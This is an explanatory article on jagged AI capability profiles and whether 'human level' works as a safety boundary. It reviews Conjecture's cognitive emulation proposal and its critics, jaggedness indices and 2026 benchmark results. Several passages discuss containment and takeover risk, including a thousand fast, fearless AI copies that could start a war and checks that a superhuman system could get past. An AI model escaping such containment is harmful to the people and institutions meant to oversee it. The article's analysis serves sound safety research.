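# Jagged AI capabilities and "human-level" as a safety boundary

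## Safety plans that rely on AI staying at human level

Several AI safety proposals depend on keeping AI systems within the range of human abilities. People have always lived and worked with agents with human abilities, and laws, contracts, audits and police forces developed around what such agents can and cannot do. On this reasoning, a system that stayed within that range would pose dangers that people already know how to handle. "Human level" then serves as a safety boundary, a capability limit meant to justify treating a system as safe to build or use under stated conditions.

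Existing AI systems perform at different levels on different tasks. A program may beat every living person at one task and do worse than most people at another that looks easier. A system's capability profile is its performance on each of a stated list of tasks, and the profile is jagged when its pattern of strengths and weaknesses differs greatly from that of humans. It is unclear what "staying at human level" would require of a system with a jagged profile.

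Two safety plans from 2023 depended on the idea of human-level AI. In July of that year OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announced a team whose goal was to build a "roughly human-level" automated alignment researcher, a system that would work out how to make later, stronger systems follow human intentions. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, which ended the plan in that form. Human level was mainly a target for OpenAI, since the system had to be good enough to do the research. Conjecture, an AI safety company that Connor Leahy co-founded in 2022, wanted human level as a limit and based a safety proposal on it.

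### Cognitive emulation

Conjecture published the proposal in February 2023 under the name cognitive emulation, or CoEm. Its favourite example was a machine "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess." The aim was to build systems whose capabilities people can bound in advance. Conjecture did not claim that these systems would be aligned, meaning that people could leave them unsupervised to pursue humanity's interests. It thought that bounding a system was far simpler than aligning it, and a useful step towards alignment.

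The first of the proposal's five parts specifies what the emulation copies. Conjecture wanted to reproduce the logic of human thought, not the neurons. Any piece of the system could be a neural network or ordinary code, so long as its outputs and effects matched what a human mind would logically do and nothing unaccounted for went on in the background. Conjecture compared this to the programming language Rust, which rules out unsafe memory access by default and requires programmers to mark exceptions with the keyword "unsafe", so that a reader of the code knows where to look. An older idea, which the economist Robin Hanson developed at length, is to scan a human brain and run the copy on a computer as an "em". The copied brain is as opaque as the original, so trusting an em means trusting the copying process, whereas trust in a CoEm is meant to come from understanding the finished machine.

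The second part is to minimise what Conjecture called "Magic", computation that works without anyone knowing how. Most modern machine learning is Magic, and so is a good deal of human intuition. Developers usually gain new capabilities by adding more Magic, in practice by putting more computing power into a black box. Conjecture accepted that some would remain and proposed keeping a record of where it is and why it is there.

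Such a record would support the third part, predicting and bounding capabilities. Developers cannot predict which abilities will appear from the power laws that describe how models improve with scale, and users kept finding new abilities in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, long after its release. Developers therefore cannot tell when an apparently harmless system has become dangerous. Conjecture hoped that they could foresee this change if they composed large systems from simpler ones and understood those simpler systems more deeply.

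Fourth, the system should stay in the human range, so that it is as safe as humans are and for the same reasons. Fifth, it should be retargetable, meaning that people can use it for many different jobs. Conjecture argued that humans already have this flexibility, since employers can pay workers to do most kinds of task, and speedrunners, who compete to finish video games fastest, put enormous effort into lowering an arbitrary number. The company expected a system with human-like cognition to be flexible in the same way, and expected that emotions, values and desires could mostly be left out.

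The result should be a powerful tool for a careful user. Conjecture acknowledged that a malicious or negligent user could still cause a disaster with it.

### The substitution test

According to Conjecture, it should be possible to replace the humans in any scheme with CoEms without breaking the scheme or drastically altering its behaviour. In a footnote, the company called this a litmus test for telling a real CoEm from "slightly fancier unaligned AGI". AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means a system that matches people across most kinds of mental work.

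If a safety plan relies on an AI being at human level, the AI must match a human in every respect the plan depends on, including unstated ones, and not only in how well it does the job. For example, imagine a hospital pharmacy where one pharmacist fills prescriptions, a second checks them, and a log records who did what. Suppose a machine replaces the second pharmacist. It might catch more dosage errors than any human checker but accept a crude forgery that any human checker would spot. The average error rate would fall, but anyone who knew about the flaw could get a forged prescription past the check. Or the machine might check prescriptions exactly as well as a person but also be able to work out from the log which local politicians have which illnesses. The pharmacy would have no rule against this, because no human checker could do it.

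This test has two problems. First, it covers *any* scheme, and no one can try them all, so successful swaps are evidence only about the schemes tried and others much like them. Second, the qualities that would make a CoEm worth building could also make it fail the test. If swapping in a CoEm changes nothing, the benefit has to come from its being cheaper, more plentiful or able to work without sleep, and each of these, taken far enough, changes how a scheme behaves.

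### The argument in five premises

Conjecture did not set out its reasoning in numbered steps. Written out, it needs these premises:

1. Human institutions can contain agents with human abilities.
2. A system within the human range meets the assumptions on which those institutions rest.
3. People can state what that range is.
4. Developers can build a system and show that it lies within the range.
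5. Such a system is useful enough to matter.

The first four together imply that existing institutions could contain the system. The fifth is the reason to build it, since Conjecture wanted to use CoEms to speed up alignment research and so get through the most dangerous period before anyone deployed an AGI.

Conjecture argued for premise 2 on the grounds that ordinary laws and regulations presuppose limits on what an agent can do, and that they will not work for AGI because nobody can ensure that the AGI will respect those limits. It listed no abilities and gave no figures to support premise 3. It made premise 4 true by definition, since a system counts as a CoEm only if people understand it well enough to ensure that its capabilities are at human level. That leaves open whether anyone can build a CoEm.

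A jagged profile calls premises 2 to 4 into question. A system that is mediocre overall can still violate an institution's assumptions with one superhuman ability. No single level describes such a system, and a test of its general performance will not reveal where it exceeds people.

Spencer Greenberg raised a version of this problem with Leahy in June 2023, on the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* Leahy summed up the idea as systems "as smart as humans and no smarter". Greenberg did not see what that could mean, since Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer of the 1990s, was already superhuman at chess, and ChatGPT had read more than any person ever has. Leahy conceded the point and withdrew the phrase. He said it was better to say that a CoEm "solves problems the way humans solve them". He expected it to outdo people in some respects, if only because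 it would not sleep or have emotional problems.

This changes the human range in premise 3 from a set of limits on performance to a class of methods, roughly those that people can write down, teach and check. Leahy cited the computer in front of him as evidence that such methods suffice for advanced work. He did not know how all of it worked, but the many thousands of people who made it had to explain their parts to one another, so an unbroken chain of human explanation ran through it and no step required a superhuman leap. Greenberg objected that scientists often follow hunches they cannot explain, and make their work checkable only afterwards, when they defend it to others. Leahy largely agreed. He thought that reproducing human intuition cleanly might take fifty years, and proposed to let large language models supply it inside a system whose other parts stay open to inspection. That brings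 back the least understood kind of component, along with whatever uneven abilities it has.

Restricting an AI to steps that a person could follow also does not, by itself, limit what it can achieve, because it might take a million of those steps in an afternoon. Leahy seems to have wanted to limit results as well, since he told Clearer Thinking that a CoEm should be unable to invent any technology that John von Neumann could not have invented. Von Neumann was among the most gifted mathematicians of the twentieth century, so this standard would put "human level" far above nearly everyone existing institutions have had to deal with.

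### Whether human institutions contain human-level agents

Premise 1 looks like the safest of the five, but it drew one of the sharpest objections. Conjecture had written that people have much experience of building systems that are broadly beneficial and safe while working within human capabilities. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI risk for many years, replied in a comment that people do not know how to do this, and that this is a major reason for the present danger. Dai argued that a corporation cannot reliably keep its most powerful leaders from racing to humiliate a rival, and that organisations whose stated purpose is safety also race and pass their results to bigger companies with few controls. Dai also cited Conjecture's own reason for not sharing technical details, which was that most other actors were racing towards the most powerful and general AI they could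 build. Those actors are all organisations of people with human abilities.

Another reader pointed out that food companies do not knowingly and routinely poison their products, that medicine seems to do more good than harm, and that both have improved greatly since Victorian times. Someone else replied that regulators have had to withdraw many drugs, and that some food manufacturers add sesame, an allergen, to their products to avoid liability. These examples don't settle much, because institutions improve over generations while people inside them continue to do harm.

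Conjecture's position was more modest than the sentence Dai attacked. In a footnote to the proposal, Conjecture says it does not believe that humans are inherently aligned, or that a human mind would stay reliable through 100,000 years of improving itself. The benefit it claims is familiarity, because people know the conditions under which human cognition works tolerably well, or in which at least "the downsides are bounded to acceptable limits". This position allows for institutions that fail often, including through embezzlement and industrial accidents, as long as the failures are of known kinds and sizes.

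Dai's example of the AI race is harder to reconcile with the premise. People with ordinary human abilities, working in ordinary companies, may be producing a harm with no known upper limit, and Conjecture itself called the technology they are building intrinsically dangerous. Even if the danger lies in the superhuman product and not in its makers, they are building it with human abilities, and institutions have not stopped them. The premise therefore needs an exception for work that produces superhuman abilities. AI research is the obvious example, and it is close to the research that Conjecture wanted CoEms to do.

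Human-level intelligence is familiar only when it also comes with human speed, numbers and emotions. Leahy asked Clearer Thinking's listeners to imagine a thousand copies of a system as clever as von Neumann, without fear or mercy, typing and reasoning ten times as fast as a person. He thought a thousand such sociopaths could probably destroy the world, or at least start a third world war. Later he described a CoEm as something that would let one person function as 1,001 AGIs. He considered this different because a CoEm is not an agent. It has no personality or aims, and a human supplies the will. That means the user, rather than the machine, has to be contained. Ministers and chief executives also command thousands of people, but many of the checks on them depend on subordinates who refuse orders, resign or talk to journalists.

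The proposal has a related gap concerning motives. Conjecture noted that legal and social arrangements assume emotional, cultural and self-preservational constraints as well as limits on capability. Fines and prison, for example, deter agents who want to avoid them. Yet the fifth part of the proposal leaves out emotions and desires, so a CoEm could stay within the human range on every ability and still be impossible to deter. A machine that wants nothing may not need deterring, but its safety would then come from its being a tool, and human experience of governing people is little evidence that such a machine is safe.

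Only a fairly narrow version of premise 1 holds. Human institutions mostly keep the harm people do within familiar limits, provided that those people act in human numbers and at human speed and have something to lose. Conjecture's founders continued to rely on a broader version. *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024) described systems that emulate human cognition as ones that "our institutions are already adapted to".

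### Early questions and criticisms

Many of the first responses asked for more detail. Three readers spent a few hours on the proposal together and published a list of questions, including what the building blocks would be, what experiment would count as CoEm research, and how anyone would reduce Magic in practice. One commenter bet that the usual alignment problems would reappear once there was a concrete research path to examine. Another thought that the text, taken by itself, was a wish rather than a research agenda. Conjecture had deliberately withheld the details, so these complaints show only that outsiders could not assess the plan. Other criticisms addressed particular premises.

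On premise 3, one reader observed that nobody knows the upper limits of human ability. People were bad at arithmetic until positional numerals were invented, and then became surprisingly good at it with the same brains. A limit based on the arithmetic of one century would have been wrong in the next. The same reader noted that the human range includes some dangerous skills, such as talking a guard into opening the door. A more favourable commenter thought the idea would translate easily into law, as a rule that an AI may do only what one could pay an employee to do, though this rule does not specify which employee's abilities set the limit.

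The three readers questioned premise 4. They argued that even if scientists fully understood the brain of a two-year-old and could say accurately what the child can do today, they might not be able to say what the same brain will do at thirty. Understanding a machine might likewise reveal its present capabilities but not its future ones, which matters for any system that keeps learning after its makers have inspected it. The readers also doubted that humans are as retargetable as Conjecture supposed. An employer can change what a worker does by changing the incentives, but it is very hard to change the goals of a neighbour who is as clever and powerful as oneself.

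Premise 5 faces a dilemma. A critic who had heard CoEm described as a human-level system that is safe to run at human speed remarked that one can get the same thing by hiring somebody. Nobody can hire the equivalent of a thousand copies running at a thousand times human speed, but that is a different system, and showing that the first is safe does not show that the second is. A cheap artificial worker at human speed would still have some value, so CoEm could survive the critic's objection as a product. The objection is more serious for CoEm as a way out of danger, because Conjecture's plan called for a vast acceleration of research, which seems to require many copies or faster-than-human speed.

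Several people also doubted that the approach would be ready in time. It resembled the hand-designed reasoning systems that researchers tried to build before neural networks overtook them. One commenter guessed that it would take ten to fifteen years, while mainstream machine learning might become catastrophically dangerous within about five. Conjecture had already admitted that its path was slower, comparing it to Deep Blue, which took a great deal of bespoke human work, rather than AlphaZero, DeepMind's later program, which is in some sense simpler and plays far better. If less scrupulous developers build powerful AI first, the bounds on a CoEm won't protect anyone from it.

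### From proposal to roadmap

CoEm changed the company before it produced any system. Many of Conjecture's researchers on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, left after the turn towards it. In December 2024 Leahy and Alfour presented CoEm as the last of five phases in a programme for treating AI as a branch of software engineering. The earlier phases were:

- a platform for running small programs that call on language models;
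- a programming language for writing such programs;
- methods for combining many of them without losing track of the whole;
- a way of teaching models new material while observing what they learn from it.

They reported that they had already done a fair amount of work on the fourth and fifth phases, but they postponed the question of what human cognition is and how to achieve it, and premise 3 depends on the answer. Neither the 2023 proposal nor the roadmap describes a finished CoEm on which outsiders could try the substitution test.

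Conjecture's reasons had also shifted somewhat. In 2023 its main argument was safety. In the roadmap, Leahy and Alfour argued that the same engineering discipline makes AI both safer and more useful, and that emulating human cognition is valuable because today's economy runs on it. They also assumed that societies would choose not to go straight for superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), and so left the worry about faster competitors to governments.

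Leahy has since gone to work on that part of the problem himself. The undated page *Connor Leahy* on the website of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns on the extinction risk from superintelligence, lists him as the organisation's US Executive Director and the founder of Conjecture, and gives his current focus as policy. According to secondary accounts, he led Conjecture until 2026 and announced in March of that year that the project was winding down.

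## Jagged capability profiles and how they are measured

On a list with only chess and conversation, Deep Blue's capability profile would be a score above every human's for chess and zero for conversation. Most profiles are harder to read, because raw scores don't show whether they are jagged. A model might get 90% on a spelling test and 40% on a set of chess problems simply because chess problems are harder for nearly everybody. Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore define jaggedness by comparison with people in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (2026). They point out that nobody is equally good at everything, and that even the average performance of a large group of people varies by task. A model counts as smooth if its scores rise and fall on the same tasks as people's, and as jagged to the extent that its pattern differs from the human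 one. A capability far above the human reference is a spike, and one far below it is a valley.

Jaggedness depends on the people a machine is compared with as well as on the machine. The same pocket calculator has a larger advantage in arithmetic over people who know only Roman numerals than over people who know Arabic numerals.

### Origins of the idea

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that computers could be superhuman at some tasks and struggle with others that seem basic. High-level reasoning took far less computation than low-level perception. Language models were later uneven in a different way. GPT-3 handled complex language tasks after seeing a few examples but was unreliable at simple arithmetic, which most people would expect a computer to get right.

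The word "jagged" comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues reported a field experiment with 758 consultants. The frontier is the boundary between the tasks a model can do and those it can't. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), using a language model greatly improved the consultants' work on tasks within its reach, but those who used it did worse on a task that was about as hard but beyond the model.

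The similar difficulty matters because the consultants could have guessed when to distrust the model if it had failed only where people also struggle. The experiment measured people working with a model, so the bad result reflects both the model's weakness and the users' failure to notice it. Any safety plan that relies on a person to check a jagged system has the same problem, because the checker's sense of what is easy comes from experience with people.

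### From test scores to a jaggedness index

Morris and colleagues proposed a way to turn this idea into a number. It begins with a list of abilities, for which they considered three kinds of source:

- Cognitive abilities, such as memory and reasoning, give a short list of ten to twenty headings. But a list drawn from human psychology may omit skills that people lack, and a high score on a cognitive test may not carry over to real work.
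- Practical skills, such as coding or writing, are easier for users to interpret. The lists can be very long, however. The American government's catalogue of occupations has 232 work activities, and its European counterpart has about 14,000 skills.
- Deployed impacts, meaning the tasks for which people actually use AI, interest policymakers most. They change with the economy and reveal a new ability only after people have begun to use it.

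The choice of which abilities to measure may matter more for a safety boundary than any later step in the calculation, because a spike in an ability left off the list will not show up in the result, whatever formula is used.

The next step is to choose a reference population. The two main options Morris and colleagues discuss are a representative sample of adults and a sample of experts. They suggest using experts when the skill has economic or safety implications. An assessment of cyber risk, for example, would compare a model with expert programmers.

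The third step puts all the tests on a common scale. For task $i$, let $x_i$ be the model's score, $\mu_i$ the average human score and $\sigma_i$ the human standard deviation, which measures how widely people's scores spread around their average. The model's standardised score is

$$z_i = \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

A $z_i$ of 2 means the model scores two human standard deviations above the human average. If human scores follow a normal distribution, about 2% of people do better.

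Some models are so far above people on some tasks that one score would swamp all the rest. On a task that no human can do at all, the human spread may be zero and the formula breaks down. Morris and colleagues therefore clip the scores at a limit $C$:

$$z'_i = \max(-C, \min(C, z_i))$$

With $C = 3$, scores above 3 are clipped to 3 and scores below −3 are clipped to −3. They admit that the limit is somewhat arbitrary and suggest tying it to a human standard, such as the 99th percentile (a $z$ of about 2.3) or the 99.9th (about 3.1). The list of clipped scores is the jaggedness profile.

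Finally, the jaggedness index $J$ is the standard deviation of those clipped scores across the $N$ tasks:

$$J = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z'_i - \bar{z}')^2}$$

Here $\bar{z}'$ is the model's average clipped score. $J$ ranges from 0, when the model is equally far from people on every task, to $C$.

Morris and colleagues worked through an example with two of Google's own models. They measured mathematics with AIME 2025, an American contest with fifteen questions, and visual reasoning with ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few coloured grids and apply it to a new one.

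| Model | Test | Human average | Human standard deviation | Model's score | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | −1.02 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 75% | 0.47 |

With only two tasks, $J$ is half the distance between the two scores. That is 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro (half of 1.99 + 1.02) and 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro (half of 2.29 − 0.47). The index fell by 0.60, so the newer model is less jagged on these two tests. Morris and colleagues offered the figures to illustrate the method and did not endorse the two benchmarks. They left measuring real models on a full list of tasks to later research.

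### What the index leaves out

Gemini 3 Pro did better than its predecessor on both tests, and its jaggedness index, $J$, fell because the weaker ability improved more than the stronger one. A system equally far above humans at everything would have a $J$ of 0, as would one that was equally bad at everything. Morris and colleagues acknowledge this, since they designed $J$ to measure the spread of abilities, not their level. A low $J$ is therefore no evidence that a system stays within human limits. They also suggest that a large change in $J$ between model generations might serve as an early warning. That could catch a sudden new spike, but it would miss a model that improved by the same amount at everything, because $J$ would not change.

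The index also gives a spike and a valley of the same size the same score. Suppose a model matches the human average on nineteen of twenty tasks. $J$ is 0.65 whether the model is three standard deviations above people on the remaining task or three below. A model that excels at breaking into computer networks could therefore get the same score as one that can't tell left from right. A spike or valley also affects the index less when the list is longer. With two tasks instead of twenty, the same spike would give an index of 1.5.

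Clipping hides how far a model surpasses the top human performers. If scores are capped at 3, a model slightly better than them can receive the same score as one a hundred times better. Abilities that no human has also score 3, and human institutions have had the least reason to prepare for them.

The tests often set a lower ceiling than the formula does. With these human figures, a perfect score gives a $z$ of only about 2.50 on AIME and about 1.57 on ARC-AGI-1. A model with perfect scores on both would therefore have an index of 0.47 and look slightly jagged. That index would reflect how hard the tests are for people, and it wouldn't show how much harder a problem the model could solve.

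The worked example also compares each model with two different groups of people. The mathematics baseline is the average score of contestants who qualified for the AIME through earlier rounds, which Morris and colleagues describe as an expert average. The visual puzzles have a general human baseline. Most adults would answer few or no AIME questions correctly, so if the mathematics baseline were also ordinary adults, Gemini 2.5 Pro's mathematics score would probably reach the limit of 3. This would raise its index from 1.50 to about 2.0.

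*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, describes a procedure that would remove this mismatch. The paper lists ten faculties. Eight are basic, including perception, attention, learning and metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several faculties. The AI and a single demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education would take the same tests, with the same instructions and the same access to tools. The AI's score on each faculty would be the percentage of the sample that it outperforms.

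Percentiles are easy to read, and using a single sample of people makes scores comparable across faculties. However, percentiles stop at 100, so a system that narrowly beats the best person in the sample gets the same score as one that beats that person by a wide margin. Burnell and colleagues have published profiles only of hypothetical systems. They say that good tests are still scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and that repeated runs of the same complex task can give very different results.

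Test conditions can determine whether AI appears stronger or weaker than humans, even with the same people and the same tasks. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a comparison on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, that Stanford's AI Index published in 2025. The best AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts when given two hours, but the humans scored twice as high as the AI when given 32 hours. Current agents are newer and may do better over long periods, but a capability profile still has to state how much time and what tools each side had.

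Developers can avoid many of these problems by publishing the whole profile with the unclipped scores, the tests' maximum scores and a description of the people. Morris and colleagues themselves recommend looking at the profile, and at spikes as well as the general level of ability. They are unsure whether jaggedness makes a system more or less dangerous. A model with superhuman skill in one domain and little common sense could cause accidents, but deep valleys might also leave a system dependent on human help and so easier to control. They call for empirical research on this question, which $J$ alone can't answer.

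### Scores that stop at the human level

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), from a group led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, instead measures how much of the ordinary human range a system covers. It takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of mental abilities that psychologists developed from a century of test results, and uses a well-educated adult as the reference person. Each of ten domains is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means that the system can do everything on the list. Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, who wrote the cognitive software roadmap with Leahy, is a co-author.

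In October 2025 they gave GPT-4, OpenAI's model from 2023, a score of 27%, and GPT-5, from August 2025, a score of 57%.

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
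| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The clearest weakness is storing memories, where the scores are zero. This domain covers learning something from recent experience and retaining it, which almost every adult can do. An example is remembering a user's correction and applying it later without being prompted.

*AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, an October 2025 AI Frontiers article co-written by one of the paper's authors, attributes the rise from GPT-4's 27 to GPT-5's 57 mainly to image support, audio support, better mathematics and a much larger context window, which is the amount of text a model can take in at once. It names visual processing and continual learning as the hardest remaining problems. In August 2026, the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and not for any model released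 in 2026.

For a safety boundary, it matters that each domain's score is capped at 10 points. GPT-5 already has full marks in mathematics, so a later model that could prove new theorems would score no higher there. A total of 57% therefore reflects a good deal about where a model falls short of human level and almost nothing about how far it exceeds that level. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to measure how far AI is from matching a person, and the cap makes sense for that purpose. A regulator who took 57% to mean "well below human level, therefore safe" would be misusing the score.

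The total also depends on how one combines the domains. An ordinary average lets strength in mathematics make up for the absence of long-term memory. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to this and applies a family of averages to the same domain scores:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

When $p = 1$, this is the ordinary average, which gives GPT-5 a score of 57%. As $p$ falls, weak domains count for more. At $p = 0$, defined as a limit, the formula becomes the geometric mean, and GPT-5's result is zero because one of its ten scores is zero. Combining the results over a range of values of $p$ gives GPT-5 about 24%. The choice between 57% and 24% depends on whether one thinks that abilities can substitute for one another. The lower figure may be a better guide to whether GPT-5 could replace a human worker in all domains, but it is no reason to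 worry less about what GPT-5 can do in the domains where it is strong.

### Inferring abilities from test questions

Most test questions need several abilities at once, so a wrong answer doesn't reveal which of them was missing. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues tried to separate the abilities statistically in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (August 2026), a report intended to help employers decide which jobs to give to AI. They wanted to predict how a system will do on tasks that nobody has tried, as Conjecture hoped to do for cognitive emulations.

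The team started with 18 abilities and wrote a scale for each, from 0 (a question does not need the ability) to 5 (it needs a very high level of it). Two language models then rated about 19,500 questions from 22 existing benchmarks on these scales. The team dropped two abilities on which the ratings disagreed, and merged the other 16 into eight broader dimensions because questions that needed one ability often needed another.

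The statistical model assumes that a system has a fixed level $c_k$ on each dimension $k$. If question $j$ has a demand of $D_{jk}$ on that dimension, the system's margin is

$$m_{jk} = c_k - D_{jk}$$

The method combines the margins on all the dimensions a question needs into a single probability of success. The lowest margins count most, so a serious weakness in one ability can make the whole answer likely to fail. The method then estimates the ability levels that best explain the record of right and wrong answers, and reports how uncertain each estimate is.

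Prunty and colleagues first tested the method on twenty simulated systems whose ability levels they had set themselves. It recovered the shape of the profiles well, with a correlation of 0.92 between true and estimated patterns. This tests the arithmetic more than the theory, because the simulated systems followed the method's assumptions. Real systems may combine their abilities differently.

They then profiled three Google models and three OpenAI models, the strongest of which was Gemini 3.1 Pro. All six had similar profiles. They were strongest on semantic memory (knowledge of facts and concepts), social cognition and language, and weakest on planning, reasoning about how to use objects, and object permanence (understanding that things still exist when out of view). The average estimates ranged from 5.59 for semantic memory to 0.29 for object permanence. Gemini 3.1 Pro stood out most in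 planning, where it scored 4.25 and the next best system scored 2.37. The systems differed much less in semantic memory and language.

These profiles are uneven, but they can't show jaggedness in Morris and colleagues' sense, because the team did not profile any people and a level of 4 in one ability is not equivalent to a level of 4 in another. The estimates for object permanence were also hard to separate from those for other dimensions. The questions came mainly from text benchmarks, which do little to test long-term planning and tool use.

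Such a profile has two further limits as a boundary. First, no question in the collection reached level 5 on any dimension and few reached level 4, so the results can't locate the upper limit of a strong ability. Second, the ratings describe what a task demands of a human. Prunty and colleagues note that human programmers rely heavily on planning and remembered procedures, while AI systems often succeed at coding by matching statistical patterns. A low estimate for planning would then be a poor reason to expect bad code. Predicting performance from these estimates is safest for a system that solves problems the way people do. Conjecture wanted to build such a system, but current models mostly don't work that way.

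### The strongest systems in late 2026

No published profile compares the leading models of late 2026 with one group of people on one broad list of tasks. Any such comparison has to draw on separate tests, most of which have no human score.

Mathematics is the clearest spike. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of its flagship model, reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level problems. Typical adults could not begin to solve these problems, so the score is a spike relative to them, however it should be compared with specialists' performance. Astra has also done well on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles without instructions that was a valley for AI models earlier in the year. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline to carry out its solutions.

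People still do better than AI models at some tasks that need no expertise. *TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) gives results, published in November, from 125 interactive spatial puzzles like those a website might use to keep out bots. In one, the player has to move a sofa around the corner of a corridor. The player clicks and drags on the screen, sees the result and tries again, with no time limit. People took about half a minute per puzzle. The table shows the percentage of puzzles that people and the three best models solved.

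| What the puzzle tests | People | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations in a scene | 97.3 | 72.0 | 62.7 | 58.7 |
| Rotating or folding objects mentally | 92.0 | 85.3 | 74.7 | 52.0 |
| Moving objects and correcting mistakes | 93.3 | 85.3 | 64.0 | 66.7 |
| Planning several steps ahead | 93.3 | 76.0 | 70.7 | 64.0 |
| Following movement over time | 94.7 | 52.0 | 54.7 | 48.0 |
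| All puzzles | 94.1 | 74.1 | 65.3 | 57.9 |

Most of the strongest models' failures came from misreading the screenshot. These models were also less consistent than people. Each puzzle had three versions, and people solved all three for 84.8% of the puzzles, compared with 58.4% for Astra.

This gap is large partly because Ding and colleagues kept a puzzle only if two members of the team could solve it easily, which built high human scores into the test. The results are good evidence that valleys exist in the best current models, but they don't show how common valleys are, because the team was looking for them.

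The gap is wider in the physical world, where robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks, according to the 2026 edition of Stanford's AI Index, as cited in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*. Reliability is a more general weakness. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, an overview from November 2026, finds that the leading systems approach or exceed human performance on some tasks but are still not stable or reliable enough in complex real-world work.

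The leading models also differ a lot from one another. *EnigmaForge* (September 2026) requires a model to work out the facts of a situation and take the action they call for. Some versions of the test don't state the problem. Claude Opus 5.5 ranked second at recovering the facts but fourteenth at acting on an unstated problem, with a score of 22.0. GPT-6 Astra scored 80.1 on the same measure and did no better when told the problem.

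Programming tests show a similar split. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) gave seven models about a hundred engineering tasks in code they had not seen before. The two best models, Opus 5.5 and Astra, had a correlation of only 0.42 between their scores on individual tasks. Their scores differed by 40 points or more on 14 tasks, with Opus ahead on eight and Astra on six. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), which gives agents long tasks to do on the command line, found that systems, performance and security work was the easiest category, with an average score of 0.73 across models, and scientific computing the hardest, at 0.30. Many of the tasks that no model solved required sustained debugging and repair.

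These three tests show that two models with similar overall results can have quite different profiles, so a limit that testers confirm for Opus 5.5 may not hold for Astra, even on the same kind of work. Without human scores, the tests can't show whether any of the differences is a spike or a valley, because people might also find scientific computing harder than systems work.

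## What "human-level" can mean

Calling a system "human-level" conveys little until someone specifies the comparison. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, finds that the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves at least three things unstated: which humans, which tasks, and what conditions of access and effort. Using human level as a limit also requires deciding how to combine scores on different tasks and how often a system must succeed at a task to count as able to do it.

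### People, tasks and conditions

Most adults have barely played chess or written a program, so it means little to say that a machine beats most adults at either. For this reason, *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, compares AI with experts. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) compares a system only with adults who have the relevant skill. It would judge a system's written English against that of people who are literate and fluent in English.

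Using experts as the benchmark is cautious for a claim that a system has reached human level, but lax for a claim that it hasn't exceeded human level. A machine that opens locks as well as the median locksmith doesn't exceed that benchmark, but it opens them far better than nearly all the people a front door is meant to keep out.

Human performance also changes over time, as the example of positional numerals showed. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme case: people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it for the answer. The paper avoids this problem by defining AGI relative to the median performance of individual humans today. A safety limit also needs to specify the date of the human performance it refers to. Otherwise, a rule such as "no better than a professional at finding flaws in software" would loosen every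 time professionals got better AI tools.

*Pathways to AGI* (2026) compares three companies' descriptions of the tasks. Microsoft's refers to human performance at all tasks, OpenAI's to "most economically valuable work", and Google's to most cognitive tasks. The word "most" doesn't specify which tasks a system may fail. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues declined to name a percentage. They expected the right figure to be very high but below 100%, since individual people's abilities are uneven too.

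The choice of tasks can greatly change the result. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate. It found that time horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software work, partly because the models perceived the screen poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do software tasks that take a professional about two hours, but its time horizon for making coffee in the real world was only about two minutes.

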